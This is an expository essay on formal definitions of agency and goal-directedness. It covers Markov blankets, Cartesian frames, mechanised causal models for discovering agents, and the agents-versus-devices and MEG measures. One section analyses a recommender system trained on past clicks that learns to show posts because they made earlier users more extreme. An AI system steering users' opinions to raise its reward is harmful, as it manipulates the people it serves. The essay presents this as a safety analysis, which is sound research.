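Abel and colleagues suggest that a Markov blanket could serve as a formal boundary. Judea Pearl introduced the term in 1988 for use in statistical inference. If $\mu$ stands for the variables inside a system, $\eta$ for those outside and $b$ for those in between, then $b$ is a Markov blanket when

$$p(\mu, \eta \mid b) = p(\mu \mid b)\, p(\eta \mid b).$$

This means that someone who knows the state of the blanket learns nothing more about the inside from learning about the outside. The usual example, which *Bayesian Mechanics for Stationary Processes* (2021) also uses, is a cell membrane, because everything that passes between the inside and the outside of a cell has to go through it. The same paper shows that, when the variables follow a Gaussian distribution, a blanket exists exactly when certain entries in the inverse of their covariance matrix are zero, so an investigator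 can look for a blanket by calculation.

The neuroscientist Karl Friston based the free energy principle, his general theory of living and other self-organising systems, on this idea. In *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019), he divides the blanket into sensory and active states. *Markov Blankets in the Brain* (2020) explains that sensory states affect internal states but are not affected by them, and active states affect external states but are not affected by them. Perception therefore crosses the boundary inward, and action crosses it outward.

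In a causal graph without loops, the blanket of a variable consists of its parents, its children, and the other parents of its children. Suppose a burglar or an earthquake can set off an alarm. The blanket of "burglar" is then the alarm and the earthquake. The earthquake is included because, once the alarm has sounded, learning of an earthquake makes a burglar less likely, even though an earthquake is not part of the burglar's physical boundary.

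*The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dolega, Dewhurst and Baltieri, 2022) raises a general objection of this kind. It distinguishes "Pearl blankets", which are tools for reasoning about a model, from "Friston blankets", which are supposed to be real boundaries in the world. Finding a Pearl blanket doesn't establish that there is a Friston blanket. *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (Seth, Korbak and Tschantz, 2022) accepts that confusing the two is dangerous, but replies that there is a continuum between them. This is plausible, since a model of a cell can track a real membrane more or less closely. But we can't tell from conditional independence alone where on the continuum a particular blanket lies. For the cell, the evidence that the membrane is a physical boundary comes largely from biology.

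Physical separation may also fail to produce a statistical blanket. Friston's theory assumes that, under some conditions, a blanket arises when the inside and the outside have no direct physical connection. *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022) questions this for two standard models of out-of-equilibrium systems. The blanket may change after it passes an outside influence to the inside, which then carries a trace of the outside that the blanket no longer does. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) applies the blanket condition to the whole course of events instead of to a single moment. It also notes that classifying objects by their blankets makes an object's type specific to its environment.

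*On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022), replying to similar criticism, concedes that blankets are rare or hard to construct in small systems but maintains that they are ubiquitous in sufficiently large ones, which include most physical systems. But if nearly every large physical system has a blanket, then so do rocks, and having one doesn't distinguish agents from other things.

A Markov blanket also doesn't determine whether the mouse's joint belongs to the agent or the environment. Over the whole course of events, the mouse's sensations and commands together separate its brain from everything else, including the joint, while its sensations and actual movements separate the brain and joint from everything else. Both sets satisfy the definition, so an investigator still has to choose between them.

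### Cartesian frames

Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, take a different approach. They don't look for the correct boundary, but provide a way to compare different ones. A Cartesian frame over a set of possible worlds $W$ is a triple

$$C = (A, E, \cdot), \qquad \cdot : A \times E \to W,$$

where $A$ is the set of options available to the agent, $E$ is the set of possible states of the environment, and $a \cdot e$ is the world that results when the agent chooses $a$ and the environment is in state $e$. If we put the joint in the environment, the mouse's frame is a table with two rows and two columns:

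| | Joint works | Joint reverses the move |
|---|---|---|
| Command "towards" | Cheese | No cheese |
| Command "away" | No cheese | Cheese |

Neither row contains "cheese" throughout, so neither command guarantees it.

Garrabrant and colleagues call moving a choice from the environment into the agent "internalizing", and the reverse "externalizing". If $X$ is the mouse's commands, $Y$ the condition of the joint and $Z$ everything else in the environment, a function $f(x,y,z)$ gives the outcome. When the joint is part of the environment, the agent's options are $X$ and the environment's states are $Y \times Z$. Internalizing the joint changes the options to $X \times Y$ and the environment's states to $Z$, but leaves $f$ the same.

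Internalizing the joint gives the mouse's table four options, one for each combination of a command and a condition of the joint, and only one state of the environment. Two options lead to cheese and two do not. Garrabrant and colleagues treat options as equivalent if they have the same outcome in every environment, so the four reduce to two, getting the cheese and not getting it. The enlarged mouse can therefore guarantee the cheese, although the set of possible outcomes has not changed.

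That credits the mouse with too much control, because it can't decide whether its joint works. A Cartesian frame assumes that the agent can freely choose among its options, so anything we move inside the boundary comes under its control. The framework also can't represent a joint that fails 10% of the time, because it doesn't yet include probabilities, which Garrabrant and colleagues leave to future work. The assumption of free choice also explains why, in the second row of the first table, the mouse falls 0.1 short of a policy that it could follow only if it controlled the joint.

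An agent can also lose options without any change in the boundary. In one of Garrabrant and colleagues' examples, a driver chooses among a seaside road, a highway and a country road, and the environment determines the weather. If she commits to avoiding the country road, that row disappears from her table, but the weather stays outside her control. Externalizing the joint instead moves its condition from the agent's options to the environment, so the condition remains in the frame. The same operation can separate one member from a team, which makes the framework useful for studying groups.

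The level of description also affects the frame. Garrabrant and colleagues describe someone who may or may not ask for chocolate in four situations, where the available snacks are only apples, only oranges, apples and chocolate, or oranges and chocolate. If the outcome is the kind of snack she gets, all four situations differ. If the outcome is only how much she enjoys it, and she likes apples and oranges equally, the four situations reduce to two, depending on whether chocolate is available. An investigator must therefore decide which outcomes to distinguish as well as where to put the boundary.

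Swapping the rows and columns of a Cartesian frame swaps the agent and the environment. The definitions in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* allow the same swap. Cartesian frames show what follows from treating one side as the agent, but they don't show that this side is an agent.

### What stays the same

Moving the boundary can change judgements that compare a system's behaviour with what it could have done, such as "optimal" and "able to guarantee", because the boundary helps determine what the system could have done. The behaviour itself stays the same. The mouse still reaches the cheese 90% of the time, the Atari program presses the same buttons, and the same combination of command and joint produces the same movement.

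Jiang's results therefore support Abel and colleagues' claim that key quantities can change with the boundary, but they don't show that moving the boundary can make a system gain or lose agency. Most of the quantities Jiang lists concern how good a policy or state is, or how accurate an estimate is. The mouse heads for the cheese wherever we draw the boundary, though a score for how strongly it pursues the cheese might differ.

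With enough information, one can convert one description of the mouse into the other. Let $q$ be the probability that the mouse commands a move towards the cheese, $r$ the probability that the joint reverses the move, and $m$ the probability that the legs move towards the cheese. Then, if the joint fails independently of the command,

$$m = q(1-r) + (1-q)r.$$

If we know that $r = 0.1$ and $m = 0.9$, then $q = 1$, so the mouse always commands the right move. Recordings of the movements alone give us only $m$. They fit both a mouse that always tries to reach the cheese but whose joint fails 10% of the time, and a mouse whose joint is sound but that turns away from the cheese 10% of the time. To tell which it is, an investigator could repair the joint and see whether the mouse still sometimes moves the wrong way.

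## Can an experiment show that something is an agent?

Kenton and colleagues would change what the mouse's actions lead to, rather than change the mouse itself by repairing its joint. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. In their example, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would probably charge something different if it found out that customers had become more sensitive to price. The rock that happens to block a pipe would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. Observation alone doesn't reveal this difference, because the price and the rock may both be ideal for some outcome before anything changes.

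The firm has to find out about the change in its customers. If it keeps its old price because it hasn't heard, that isn't evidence against its being an agent. Investigators can tell people about a change, but a mouse has to learn about it from repeated trials.

### The mouse on ice

Kenton and colleagues work through a small example. A mouse stands in the middle of three squares and chooses left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability $p = 0.75$ and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability $q = 0.9$ and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of finding the cheese is

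$$P(\text{cheese} \mid \text{right}) = pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70.$$

The 0.025 is the chance that the mouse slips to the left and the cheese is there. If the mouse chooses left, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.30. Suppose an investigator moves the cheese so that it is on the right only 10% of the time. The chances for left and right then swap, and a mouse that wants cheese and knows about the change will choose left.

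Some changes should make no difference to the mouse. The formula above is equivalent to

$$P(\text{cheese} \mid \text{right}) = \tfrac{1}{2} + 2\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\left(q - \tfrac{1}{2}\right),$$

so right is the better choice whenever $p$ and $q$ are both above one half or both below it. Making the ice more slippery, so that $p$ falls from 0.75 to 0.6, reduces the mouse's chance from 0.70 to 0.58, but right is still the better choice. An investigator who tried only this change would see no response and might wrongly conclude that the mouse doesn't adapt. To get a response from the ice alone, she would have to make the mouse slip more often than not.

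### Variables that stand for rules

Let $D$ be the mouse's choice, $X$ the square it ends up on, and $U$ its utility, which is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. The ordinary causal graph is $D \to X \to U$. This graph can't show that the mouse would follow a different rule if the cheese moved. Kenton and colleagues therefore pair each variable with a mechanism variable, which represents the rule that governs it. They mark mechanism variables with a tilde and call the result a mechanised model.

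| Variable | Its mechanism variable | Intervening on the variable | Intervening on the mechanism variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| $D$, the mouse's choice | $\tilde D$, the mouse's decision rule | Push the mouse to the right once | Make the mouse follow a given rule in every trial |
| $X$, where it ends up | $\tilde X$, the value of $p$ | Carry the mouse to the left square once | Change the ice for every trial |
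| $U$, whether it gets the cheese | $\tilde U$, the value of $q$ | Hand the mouse the cheese once | Change how often the cheese is on the right |

Kenton and colleagues assume that the mouse learns from earlier trials and gets no warning of a change in the current one, so it can adapt only to changes in a mechanism variable. To measure $\tilde D$, an investigator watches many trials after the mouse has finished learning, though strictly she would need infinitely many.

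Researchers who study causation usually assume that mechanisms are independent, so that changing one leaves the others as they were. For example, the physical law that relates altitude to air temperature is the same in mountainous and flat countries. Agents break this assumption. The mouse's decision rule changes when the ice or the cheese changes, and this dependence gives the arrows $\tilde X \to \tilde D$ and $\tilde U \to \tilde D$, which run in the opposite direction to $D \to X \to U$. Kenton and colleagues connect this with Scott Garrabrant's suggestion that agents are ways for the future to influence the past, through the agent's model of the future.

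### Ends and means

The mouse responds to changes in both the ice and the cheese, but it wants only the cheese. To separate ends from means, Kenton and colleagues pick out certain arrows between mechanism variables as *terminal*. An arrow $\tilde W \to \tilde V$ is terminal if it meets two conditions:

- $\tilde V$ still responds to $\tilde W$ when $W$ no longer affects the variables directly downstream of it.
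- $\tilde V$ stops responding to $\tilde W$ when $V$ no longer affects the variables directly downstream of it.

The investigator removes these effects by changing the rules of the downstream variables so that they ignore their inputs. The system must be able to learn about this change.

The arrow from the cheese's location to the mouse's rule, $\tilde U \to \tilde D$, is terminal because $U$ has no downstream effects to cut off, so the mouse keeps responding to where the cheese is. If the investigator moves the mouse to a random square regardless of its choice, the choice no longer matters, and the mouse has no reason to respond to the cheese's location.

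The arrow from the ice, $\tilde X \to \tilde D$, is not terminal. If the mouse is equally likely to get cheese wherever it ends up, it has no reason to care whether it slips. The mouse values its position only as a means of getting the cheese.

### From experiments to a diagram

Algorithm 1 infers the arrows from the results of interventions. For every pair of variables, including mechanism variables, it checks whether the distribution of one changes when an investigator sets the other to different values and holds everything else fixed. If it does, the algorithm adds an arrow. If the resulting graph is not a mechanised model, for example because some variable has no mechanism variable, the algorithm stops with an error. Otherwise it checks which arrows between mechanism variables are terminal.

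Algorithm 2 requires no further experiments. For every terminal arrow $\tilde W \to \tilde V$, it labels $V$ a decision and $W$ a utility. It labels all remaining variables chance. It assigns decisions and utilities to the same agent if a chain of terminal arrows connects them. For the mouse on ice, it identifies one agent, with decision $D$ and utility $U$. If no mechanism responds to any other, it identifies no agents.

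The number of experiments could be very large. In comments on the AI Alignment Forum summary he wrote with colleagues, Zachary Kenton estimated that the running time grows with the square of the number of variables. The number of pairs does grow that way, but for each pair, Algorithm 1 may have to try every combination of settings of the other variables before it can rule out an arrow. With ten ordinary variables and their ten mechanism variables, each with only two settings, there would be 380 ordered pairs and about 262,000 combinations for each, or roughly 100 million comparisons. Faster methods exist, but they require further assumptions. Tom Everitt, a co-author, replied that the main value of the work is conceptual clarification, and that whether practical algorithms exist is "almost irrelevant".

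### What the theorem assumes

Theorem 1 concerns a system that really does contain agents with decisions and utilities. If five assumptions hold, Algorithm 1 followed by Algorithm 2 recovers the correct diagram, including which decisions and utilities belong to which agent. In plain words, the assumptions are:

1. Each agent's decisions and utilities form a single connected group, separate from every other agent's, in which decisions affect utilities.
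2. Whatever the investigator changes, every agent responds with the best policy available to it, given what the other agents do.
3. An agent that is indifferent between several policies always breaks the tie in the same way, so it never switches without a reason.
4. Only the mechanisms of decisions have terminal arrows leading into them.
5. The investigator can make any variable depend on its inputs in any way she likes.

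In the main step of the proof, an agent chooses between two options, 0 and 1, and receives a utility of 1 for choosing 1 and nothing for choosing 0. The agent chooses 1. If the investigator swaps the utilities, the agent chooses 0. If the investigator then stops the decision from affecting anything, both options are equally good, so the agent has no reason to switch, whatever else the investigator changes. The arrow from the utility's mechanism to the decision's mechanism is therefore terminal.

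Kenton and colleagues consider the first assumption the most restrictive, because it excludes some cases they would like to cover, such as a team whose members share a goal, or a pair of agents in which one can affect its own utility only through the other's expectations. For example, a supplier chooses the quality of its parts, and a buyer who can't inspect them decides how many to order. Leaving costs aside, the quality of a delivery has no direct effect on the supplier's income, but a supplier that regularly sends good parts will get more orders. Algorithm 2 does not identify the supplier's choice of quality as a decision.

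The assumptions of perfect responses and unlimited interventions are harder to meet in real systems. Mice learn slowly and people misjudge their situation, so their responses are imperfect. Experimenters also cannot change real systems as freely as a programmer can change the rules of a simulation. For example, nobody can make a firm's customers buy more whenever the price goes up.

Weaker conditions are enough if the investigator only wants to avoid missing a decision. The model must include the utility or a variable on a causal path to it, and that variable must matter enough to the agent to shape its behaviour. The investigator must also be able to make changes that alter the agent's best policy and that the agent can respond to. But under these weaker conditions, the algorithms may also label some non-decision variables as decisions.

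The assumption that only decisions have incoming terminal arrows rules out such false positives by stipulation. The theorem therefore shows that the algorithms find all the agents, and nothing else, if agents are the only things that adapt in the relevant way. It can't show that everything that adapts in this way is an agent. That is a question about the definition of agency, best judged by looking at difficult cases.

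### Thermostats and frozen policies

| System | Change in what its output leads to | Does it adapt? | Is it an agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock blocking a pipe | The pipe is wider | No | No |
| Thermostat | The heater cools the room | No | No |
| Thermostat and its designers | The same, and the designers know | Yes, they build it differently | Yes |
| Trained policy that no longer learns | Its actions have different effects | Generally no | Generally no |
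| Training process | The same, during training | Yes, it produces a different policy | Yes |
| Human being | Actions have different effects, and she knows | Usually | Yes |

Most reinforcement learning systems stop learning once training ends, so Kenton and colleagues classify the training process as an agent, but generally not the policy it produces. They admit that having to consider how a system came about may seem inconvenient, but they consider it an important insight that simple agents owe much of their goal-directedness to the process that created them.

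Ryan Carey, commenting on the forum post, asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy. Everitt replied that the reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so it reflects a decision by evolution, just as a thermostat inherits its agency from its designers. He contrasted these with "proper agents", such as humans, who can adapt to a new environment without evolving again. Everitt's answer is consistent, but it applies to far more than reflexes. A tortoise's shell would presumably also be different if its ancestors had faced other predators. If we always include the creation process, almost any feature of an organism reflects a "decision" by evolution. We then need Everitt's idea of a proper agent to explain what is special about the tortoise as a whole, and he described his thoughts on proper agents as half-developed.

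Some systems still adapt after their training has ended. For example, a language model might press one of two buttons to open a door, with a record of its earlier presses included in its input. If an engineer swaps the buttons, the model may start pressing the other one after a few failures, although its weights, the numbers that training adjusted, haven't changed. If we treat each press as a separate trial, the model has learned from earlier trials and changed its rule, so it passes the test. If we treat the entire session as one trial that starts with an empty record, the model follows the same rule for turning records into presses however the buttons are wired, so it fails. An ordinary thermostat fails either way because it doesn't use a record of its past, so the verdict on the thermostat is more secure than the general verdict on frozen policies.

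*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) uses a similar criterion. It denies "functional agency" to thermostats, which can't adapt when their actions start to have different results, and to objects that achieve outcomes purely by accident. But it treats functional agency as a matter of degree. Its examples include a robotic gripper that partly compensates when one of its parts becomes less responsive.

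The test doesn't reveal how a system adapts. The average price in a market might change because managers reconsider their prices, or because firms that charge the wrong price go bankrupt and others replace them. Ohmura and colleagues criticise the test, among other accounts, for not identifying a mechanism. For Kenton and colleagues this is partly an advantage, because they can apply one definition to a person, a training process, and a thermostat together with its designers.

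### Influence that an ordinary diagram hides

Kenton and colleagues use mechanism variables to re-examine a proposal for making recommender systems safer. A system that earns reward for clicks may push users towards extreme views, because people with extreme views are more predictable. *Agent Incentives* therefore suggested rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, rather than for actual clicks. In the ordinary diagram, the recommended posts affect the user's later opinions, but those opinions don't affect the predicted clicks, so *Agent Incentives* concluded that the system has no incentive to control the user's opinions.

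Kenton and colleagues ask where the predictions come from. Companies commonly train such models on records of what earlier users clicked. Suppose some posts made earlier users more extreme, and those users then clicked more. The model learns that these posts lead to clicks, and the recommender learns to show them. If people's opinions had responded differently to the posts, the records would have been different, and so would the predictions and the recommender's policy. In symbols, with $H_2$ for the user's later opinions, $U$ for predicted clicks and $D$ for the choice of post,

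$$\tilde H_2 \to \tilde U \to \tilde D.$$

Kenton and colleagues interpret this path as showing that the system may be influencing users in a goal-directed way. The ordinary diagram correctly shows that the system earns its predicted clicks whether or not the current user's opinions change, but it omits that the system chooses the post partly because the post changed other people's opinions. If the designers obtained the predictions by a method that doesn't depend on how opinions respond, the path would disappear, but the ordinary diagram would stay the same.

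Algorithm 2 doesn't solve this problem. It uses the mechanised graph to label decisions and utilities, but its output is an ordinary diagram, which leaves out the arrow $\tilde H_2 \to \tilde U$. The influence is visible only in the mechanised graph. Kenton and colleagues conclude that we can trust an analysis of incentives based on ordinary diagrams only if no mechanisms except those of decisions respond to other mechanisms.

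### Leaving a variable out

The labels "decision" and "utility" depend on which variables the investigator includes. If she leaves out a utility but includes the variables that directly affect it, the algorithms label those variables as utilities. If she leaves out a decision but includes the variables it directly affects, they label those variables as decisions. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a designer who draws a blueprint for a thermometer. The blueprint affects which thermometer gets made, and the thermometer affects whether the reading is correct.

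| Variables in the model | Decision | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correctness | Blueprint | Correctness |
| Thermometer, correctness | Thermometer | Correctness |
| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

If temperature had a different scale, the designer would draw a different blueprint, and the workshop would make a different thermometer. The model without a blueprint shows only the change in the thermometer, so the thermometer counts as the decision. Kenton and colleagues think none of the three answers is unreasonable. Somebody did decide to make that kind of thermometer, and the designer did want the blueprint to produce it. Kenton and colleagues call the choice of variables a frame, as Abel and colleagues later did. *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) reproduces the abstract of the 2023 journal version, which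 says that the algorithm discovers agents "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions". The abstract of the 2022 version doesn't include this qualification.

The same thing can happen to the rock. Suppose a plumber picks a stone that exactly fits a pipe. If the model includes the stone's size and the flow of water but not the plumber, the test classifies the size as a decision, because she would have picked a bigger stone for a wider pipe. It would not classify the size of an identical stone that way if the stone had rolled into the pipe by itself. The test detects a real difference in the stones' histories, not in the stones themselves.

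On the forum, Kenton said he expected that describing a system with fewer, coarser variables could change the number of agents and the labels, but not whether the algorithms find any agency at all. He had no results to support this. His expectation can't hold for every choice of variables, because a model that includes the mouse's choice but nothing the choice affects has no terminal arrows.

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) compares a detailed mechanised model with a simpler one that summarises it, and shows formally that a variable in the simpler model can't be a non-trivial agent if two conditions hold. The summary must lose no information about the variable's inputs, and each of the detailed mechanisms behind the variable must have one fixed setting, whatever the other mechanisms are. A thermostat shows why the condition about inputs matters. It always does the same thing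 at a given temperature, but if a model leaves out the temperature, all that remains of the thermostat's rule is how often the heating is on. That changes with the weather, so a fixed rule can look like one that adapts.

### What an investigator must be able to change

Kenton and colleagues require a clear procedure for measuring and setting every variable, including every mechanism variable. Without one, they argue, it is unclear what it means for one variable to cause another. The mouse example is fairly easy, because an experimenter can move the cheese and scatter sand on the ice. But no experimenter can set a firm's customers to a chosen level of price sensitivity. Algorithm 1 also holds fixed every mechanism except the one under observation, so an experimenter studying two competing firms would have to dictate one firm's pricing rule while observing the other's. For a training process,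 the experimenter must retrain the system for each new setting of the environment.

Kenton and colleagues expect their methods to be most useful in software simulations, where experiments are easy to run. They also say that an investigator can carry out the experiments in thought, as they do with their own examples, including the mouse on ice. A thought experiment can expose a mistake in a diagram, as it did for the recommender. But it relies on what we already believe about how the system would respond, so it is a poor way to discover an agent where nobody expected one.

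### Which variables are the rules?

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) raise a more basic objection in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. *Discovering Agents*, which Matt MacDermott and Tom Everitt also worked on, never defines what makes a variable a mechanism, and the same causal model can be written with or without mechanism variables. In their example, a mouse sees whether the cheese is on the left or the right and goes to it. They say that the algorithm finds an agent in the version with mechanism variables and none in the version without, although the two are essentially the same model. Algorithm 1 would actually stop with an error on the version without them, but an investigator must still decide which variables are mechanisms, with no rule for doing so.

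Whether water in a forked pipe seems to make a decision depends on how we describe the valves. Each branch ends in a valve, and only one valve is open, so the water leaves that way. We could treat the valve positions as part of the mechanism that determines whether the water gets out, just as Kenton and colleagues treat the location of the cheese. The water's route then looks very much like a decision. The water switches branches when we close one valve and open the other. When both valves are equally open, the choice of branch doesn't affect whether the water gets out, and the water splits evenly between the branches, even if we open both valves a little further. But we could also treat the valves as an ordinary variable that affects the route. The water then always follows the rule "leave by the open branch", and nothing about it adapts.

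We can likewise redescribe the mouse that sees the cheese as following the fixed rule "go to the cheese". But an investigator can make the cheese disappear whenever the mouse walks towards it and drop into the opposite square whenever the mouse walks away. A mouse that learns will start walking away from the cheese. No similar change would make water leave through a closed valve. The choice of labels therefore matters less for a system that can adapt to many kinds of change than for one that responds to a single kind.

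Carey made a related objection on the forum. He argued that the definition works well once someone has divided the variables into rules and ordinary variables, but that there is no full procedure for doing this in a physical system, and perhaps no objectively right answer. In his view, the definition does more to show how hard it is to identify agents than how to do it in practice.

Everitt agreed that the method relies on such a division, but pointed to an appendix that derives one from repetition. It describes a program that repeatedly chooses among options with uncertain rewards, such as slot machines. Write $X^1$ and $U^1$ for its choice and reward in the first round, and $X^2$ and $U^2$ for those in the second. What happens in the first round affects the rule that the program uses in the second, so there is a path

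$$\tilde U^1 \to U^1 \to \tilde X^2.$$

If we leave out the ordinary variables of the first round, which are its events, this becomes a direct arrow, $\tilde U^1 \to \tilde X^2$. We then combine the mechanism variables of the two rounds, which are whatever governs the events of each round, and get $\tilde U \to \tilde X$. This arrow means that the program's rule for choosing responds to the rule that determines the rewards.

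This answer works well for slot machines and laboratory mice, where it is obvious what a round is. It is less helpful for the language model with the two buttons, because the verdict depends on whether a round is a single press or an entire session. It also doesn't tell us how to divide up a decision that happens only once, such as a merger between two firms. MacDermott and colleagues avoid the problem by defining their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, in ordinary causal models, which don't need mechanism variables.

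## Can goal-directedness be measured on a scale?

Dennett's test measures how much better we can predict something by treating it as a rational agent, but it doesn't specify what to compare those predictions with. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) compare them with predictions from a mechanical description. Their method uses a record of a system's inputs and outputs to calculate the probability that the system is an agent rather than a "device". They describe a device by a rule that turns inputs into outputs, and an agent by the function it optimises.

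Newton's laws directly predict that a falling stone's path is a parabola, and saying that the stone wants to reach the ground wouldn't explain that shape. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it's below 20°, start heating" and "keep the room close to 20°" are about equally simple. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, contains a network that can choose good moves just by reacting to the board, without looking ahead. Orseau and colleagues still think there is a strong case for taking the intentional stance toward this network, because a mechanical description of it would be a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short.

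To turn this into a probability, let $x$ be the system's inputs and $y$ its outputs. $M_d(y \mid x)$ is the probability of those outputs if the system is a device, averaged over all the devices under consideration. $M_g(y \mid x)$ is the corresponding probability if it is an agent, averaged over possible goals. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{agent} \mid x, y) = \frac{M_g(y \mid x)}{M_g(y \mid x) + M_d(y \mid x)}.$$

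### Six paths through a maze

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves around a maze containing four coloured balloons. In the device model, the triangle's next move depends only on its last move and what is directly in front of it. This gives 24 possible situations and about $10^{14}$ fixed rules. In the agent model, the triangle takes the shortest route to one balloon, but makes a mistake with some probability. The model averages over all values of that probability, so a triangle that makes mistakes can still count as an agent.

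The experimenters then made the triangle follow various paths. The table gives each model's "surprise", minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the path. Lower surprise means a better prediction.

| Path | Surprise, device model | Surprise, agent model | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
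| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Heads for one balloon, then for another | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device (92%) |

For the path to the magenta balloon, the difference of 6.85 means that the path was about 940 times as probable under the agent model as under the device model. The path to the blue balloon is a more interesting success, because the triangle took nearly twice as long as necessary and still counted as an agent. It did so because the blue balloon is hard to reach, and a device would be unlikely to get there at all.

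These verdicts depend on what the researchers put into the two models. The agent model includes only the four balloons as goals, so it cannot describe the triangle that turns at walls as wanting to avoid them. The path with the change of direction counts as an agent's only because Orseau and colleagues used a version of the agent model in which goals can change. Without this, the agent model's surprise rises to 92.14, and the verdict becomes "device". The method can only divide the probability between its two models, so it classifies the random path as a device's even though neither model predicts it well. Guessing each of the four moves with equal probability would give a surprise of $100 \ln 4 \approx 138.6$, which is lower than either model's.

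A more general set of devices would not remove the dependence. Orseau and colleagues consider including every possible computer program as a device, with shorter programs counting for more. But one such program takes a goal and works out the best way to reach it. Any agent can then be redescribed as a device by including that planner, which adds only a fixed length to the program, so the evidence for agency can never exceed a fixed amount, however long we watch. They suggest penalising slow programs, since planning takes time. But the agent model's own planning is not penalised, so everything may start to look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest a heavier penalty on complicated goals. Orseau and colleagues accept that somebody has to set these penalties, and they call their result a subjective probability that reflects the observer's biases and background knowledge.

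### Accidents and simple behaviour

Kenton and colleagues have two objections to this method. The first is that it considers only what a system actually does, so it may count something as an agent because its behaviour happens to be ideal for some purpose, like the rock that exactly fits a pipe. The second is that it can't work when a system has very few possible behaviours. If a system makes a single choice between left and right, "it goes right" is already as short as a description can be, so mentioning a goal can't shorten it.

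The second objection weakens the first in the case of the rock. "It stays the same size" is at least as simple as "it wants to block the pipe", so the method would probably leave the rock unclassified or call it a device. The first objection matters more for complicated behaviour, but such behaviour is unlikely to be ideal for a simple purpose by accident. Somebody usually trained or designed the system, as with AlphaGo's network. The two accounts classify such a network differently. Orseau and colleagues would treat the finished network as an agent because a goal describes its moves concisely. Kenton and colleagues generally would not, because the network no longer learns.

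### Comparing a goal with chance

MacDermott and colleagues propose a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It is high when the hypothesis that a system pursues a particular goal predicts its decisions much better than the hypothesis that it chooses at random. To calculate MEG, the investigator supplies a causal model, specifies which variables are decisions, and proposes a utility function. Orseau and colleagues instead compare the goal-directed hypothesis with a mechanical model and calculate the probability that the system is an agent.

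A goal alone doesn't predict behaviour, because a system may be good or bad at achieving it. MacDermott and colleagues consider every possible level of success, because they don't want to assume that only perfect agents have goals. But different policies can achieve the same level of success. Suppose a mouse is equally likely to see cheese on its left or its right. It can get the cheese 80% of the time by heading for it 80% of the time on each side, or by always heading for cheese on the right and heading for cheese on the left only 60% of the time. The second policy includes a preference for the right that the goal of getting cheese doesn't explain.

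For each success rate, MEG therefore uses the policy with the highest entropy, meaning the most random one. Modeling the mouse this way requires assuming only that it wants cheese and gets it at that rate. For a success rate of 80%, the most random policy is the even-handed one.

Write $\Pi^{\text{maxent}}_U$ for the set of these most random policies, one or more for each achievable level of the utility $U$. The score of a policy $\pi$ is

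$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi' \in \Pi^{\text{maxent}}_U} \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{D} \left(\log \pi'(D \mid \text{Pa}_D) - \log \frac{1}{|\text{dom}(D)|}\right)\right].$$

Here $D$ ranges over the system's decisions, $\text{Pa}_D$ is what the system observes before each decision, and $|\text{dom}(D)|$ is the number of options it has. The first logarithm measures how well the goal predicts the decision, and the second measures how well random guessing does. The average is over the system's actual behavior, and the maximum selects the level of success that best fits that behavior.

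When there is only one decision, the most random policies have a simple form:

$$\pi'(d \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U \mid d, s]}}{\sum_{d'} e^{\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U \mid d', s]}}.$$

The number $\beta$ measures how reliably the system chooses the better option $d$ in situation $s$. At $\beta = 0$ it chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows it approaches perfection. If cheese is worth $+1$ and no cheese $-1$, a mouse that heads for the cheese 80% of the time has $\beta = \ln 2$. Its score is

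$$0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 - \ln \tfrac{1}{2} \approx -0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.$$

For a mouse that always heads for the cheese, the goal predicts every decision with certainty, so the first part is 0 and the score is 0.69.

MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence that behaviour provides for a goal-directed policy over a random one. Each trial of the perfect mouse doubles the odds in favour of the goal, since $e^{0.69} \approx 2$. Each trial of the 80% mouse multiplies them by about 1.2 on average, so twenty trials would typically favour the goal by nearly 50 to 1. Orseau and colleagues' probability usually moves towards 0 or 1 as evidence accumulates. MEG instead measures the evidence per run, so the 80% mouse's score stays low however long we watch it.

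The mouse that prefers the right also scores 0.19. Its decisions are more predictable than those of the mouse with no side preference, but only because it favors one side, and that doesn't raise its score under the hypothesis that it wants cheese.

### What the score guarantees

Economists usually treat a utility function as unchanged if one multiplies all its values by a positive number or adds a constant. These changes don't affect MEG either, but MacDermott and colleagues show that they can affect older methods for inferring goals from behaviour. If we fix $\beta$ at 1 and insert the utility function into the formula above, the average log-probability of the perfect mouse's choices is $-0.13$. If we double all the utilities, to $+2$ and $-2$, it becomes $-0.018$, so the mouse seems to want cheese more, although its preferences haven't changed. MEG avoids this by using the best $\beta$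 for each utility function, so doubling the utilities halves $\beta$ and leaves the prediction the same.

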